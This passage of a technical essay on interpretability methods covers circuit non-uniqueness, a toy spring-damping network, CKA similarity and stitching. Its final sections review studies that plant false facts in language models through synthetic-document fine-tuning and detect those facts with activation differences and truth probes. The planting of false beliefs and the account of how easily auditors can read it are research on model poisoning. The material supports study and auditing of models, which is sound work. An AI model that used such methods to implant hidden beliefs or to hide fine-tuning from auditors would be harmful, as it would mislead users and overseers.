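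They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where each could be running. They tested each placement by changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the matching change in the network's activations, and comparing the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 placements altogether. So even if an algorithm taken from the informed network fits the unaided one under intervention, a rival algorithm might fit just as well. To favor one algorithm, a researcher also has to show that its rivals fail the same test.

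The problem worsened as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This supports using varied tasks, but in a knowledge ablation any extra target is itself injected knowledge, so both networks would need it.

Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique if it predicts behavior and lets people control it. For some purposes it doesn't. For example, it can be true that changing a certain activation changes the predicted damping even if there are other explanations of the network. It is harder to defend the claim that the network learned the equation $v' = -kq - cv$, because that claim rules out other methods.

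Two circuits can also look different and do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those extracted with common words worked broadly on rare words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The team checked its tests on small transformers trained to follow two different rules, and the tests detected a difference.

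Circuits that look different can also function differently. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that different defensible choices of analysis produced different circuits, which were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a language model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. A difference in circuits between an informed and an unaided network is therefore weak evidence until the researcher has run each circuit on the other's test cases and repeated the extraction within one network to see how much the circuit varies.

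### A graded series of priors

A reasonable reply to the objection about the informed network is to vary the strength of the prior knowledge and look for the point where the solution changes, rather than compare two extremes. Zhong and colleagues varied the mixture of attention types in this way, and Liu and colleagues varied the length of the window in their orbit experiments.

For the spring, the researcher can add random noise to the supplied $c$. Very heavy noise makes the input useless, so the network is effectively unaided but has the same architecture as the others. Each subsequent group of networks gets less noise. In the test, the supplied value is 0.2, but the positions come from a spring with $c = 0.6$. A network that relies on the input will predict that 73% of the swing remains after one oscillation, while one that works out the damping from the positions will predict 39%.

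If the forecasts stay near 39% throughout the series, the informed networks still infer the damping as the unaided ones do, and studying them may be informative. If the forecasts jump to 73% at some noise level, networks beyond that level no longer make the inference the researcher wanted to study, which is a reason to distrust them as a guide.

This test doesn't remove the need to examine the unaided network, since a solution can change in ways the test would miss. Averages can also mislead. If half the seeds switch at a given noise level and half don't, the mean looks like a compromise that no network uses, so researchers should plot every seed. The switching point may also change with network size, as Zhong and colleagues found.

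### Comparing activations directly

Another approach compares the two networks' activations as a whole, without choosing a quantity to probe. The comparison can't simply match units by number, such as unit 7 in one network with unit 7 in the other. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes that the hidden neurons of different networks have no natural correspondence. In the small spring network, swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves every forecast unchanged. Its 32 units can be ordered in about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ ways, and the random starting weights determine which ordering training produces. A variable may also be spread over many units in one network and concentrated in a few in the other.

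Linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA, avoids the matching problem. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it. The researcher runs both networks on the same $n$ inputs and records the activations in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's average, the score is

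$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In effect, the score measures whether inputs that look alike to one network also look alike to the other. It runs from 0 to 1, and reordering the units, rotating the activations or rescaling them all by the same factor leaves it unchanged.

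The similarity score depends on the number of inputs, $n$. Two unrelated sets of random activations with $d$ units each score roughly $d/(n+d)$, which for 32 units is 0.5 with 32 inputs and 0.01 with 3,200. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this kind of bias.

A CKA score of 0.84 between an informed and an unaided network means little by itself, because two unaided networks with different seeds might also score 0.84. With five seeds of each kind, there are ten pairs of unaided networks, ten pairs of informed ones and 25 mixed pairs. Knowledge has a detectable effect only if the mixed pairs are less similar than the pairs of the same kind. Because the pairs share networks, they aren't independent. A fair test is to compute the difference in similarity between same-kind and mixed pairs for all 126 ways of dividing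 the ten networks into two groups of five, and check whether the real division gives an unusually large difference.

Even a gap that stands out can mislead about what information the networks contain. Suppose one network's activations are $q$ and $v$, and another's are $q$, $v$ and $c$, with all three independent and on the same scale. Their CKA is $2/\sqrt{6} = 0.82$. If the second network stores $c$ at a third of that scale, the score rises to 0.997, although the first network still has no information about damping. A network that stores $q$ and $3v$ has the same information as the first, but their score is only 0.78. CKA gives most weight to whatever varies most in the activations, which need not be what matters for the forecast.

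The score also can't identify what has changed or whether the network uses it. When Internò and colleagues compared their orbit transformer before and after full fine-tuning, CKA fell sharply in the deep blocks, which showed where the damage was but not what the network had lost. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) contrasts similarity scores with stitching, a more functional comparison. The researcher fits a linear map from one network's activations to the other's and lets the second network finish the computation. The networks with $v$ and $3v$ would pass this test perfectly, and the network without $c$ would produce forecasts with the wrong damping. Stitching can still succeed by drawing on information that the first network holds but never uses.

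### Planted facts in language models

Outside a simulator, nobody has a complete list of the rules, and retraining a large language model without one piece of knowledge usually costs too much. Researchers can do nearly the reverse and add a known fact to a trained model by fine-tuning it on documents that assert the fact. The fine-tuned copy is then the informed network. Its units largely keep their roles because it starts from the original's weights, so subtracting one network's activations from the other's does make sense here.

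Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals. Fine-tuning had planted false facts in 20 of them, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F. They ran each pair of models on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. When they translated the cake model's difference into words, the results included "culinary". Adding the difference to the activations during an unrelated conversation produced text like the fine-tuning documents.

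An AI agent that received these results and could send the models five prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the activation differences, the best agent identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Much of this difference came from how the researchers had injected the fact, rather than from how language models store facts in general. Minder and colleagues' explanation is that every training document was about the same subject, so the model could lower its loss by favouring that subject all the time. When they removed the activation difference, predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse, but predictions of ordinary text improved in two of the three models they tested. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, though in one small model it also weakened the belief in the planted fact. Broad training for conversation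 left little or no trace of this kind.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared planted facts with genuine knowledge more directly. They fine-tuned models on 40,000 synthetic documents for each fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. A standard probe, trained on general knowledge to separate true statements from false ones, classified most of the planted falsehoods as true, and the exceptions were mainly the most absurd ones.

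They then made the test harder by planting 20 false and 20 true facts in one model. They trained probes to tell false statements from true ones, including statements about 20 facts they had not planted. The planted true facts work like placebo knowledge, because a probe that only detects planting would wrongly flag them too. The probes caught most of the planted falsehoods. They missed the most plausible ones, which were all the invented events from after the model's original training data ended and three of the five falsehoods about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves the planted fact. Their synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary text, and the probes may have picked up on that.

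One of their planted facts was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The fine-tuned model used this law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. Fine-tuning had added the new law without fully displacing the inverse square law. A network trained from the start on data from a world with inverse cube gravity would not have learned the inverse square law.

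The stage at which knowledge is injected also affects the result. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compared training new beliefs into a finished chat model with training them into the earlier version, before it learned to follow instructions, and then transferring the change to the chat model. Models trained directly in chat form were 30 to 46 percentage points more likely to treat made-up entities from the training material as real. They also began to treat well-known fiction as real. In ordinary training, a model picks up knowledge gradually, in many contexts and alongside everything else it is learning, so knowledge injected late and in concentrated form is a doubtful substitute.

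A better-controlled version would plant different invented facts in two copies of a model, using the same number and style of documents for each and plenty of ordinary text. Comparing the copies with each other instead of the original would cancel much of the effect of fine-tuning itself. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes a useful check on such models, measuring how easily their responses and activations reveal the fine-tuning. But comparing the copies can only show how a model stores the planted fact. The original model was already trained on ordinary text about cakes and gravity, so it is not unaided in the sense that the spring network is.
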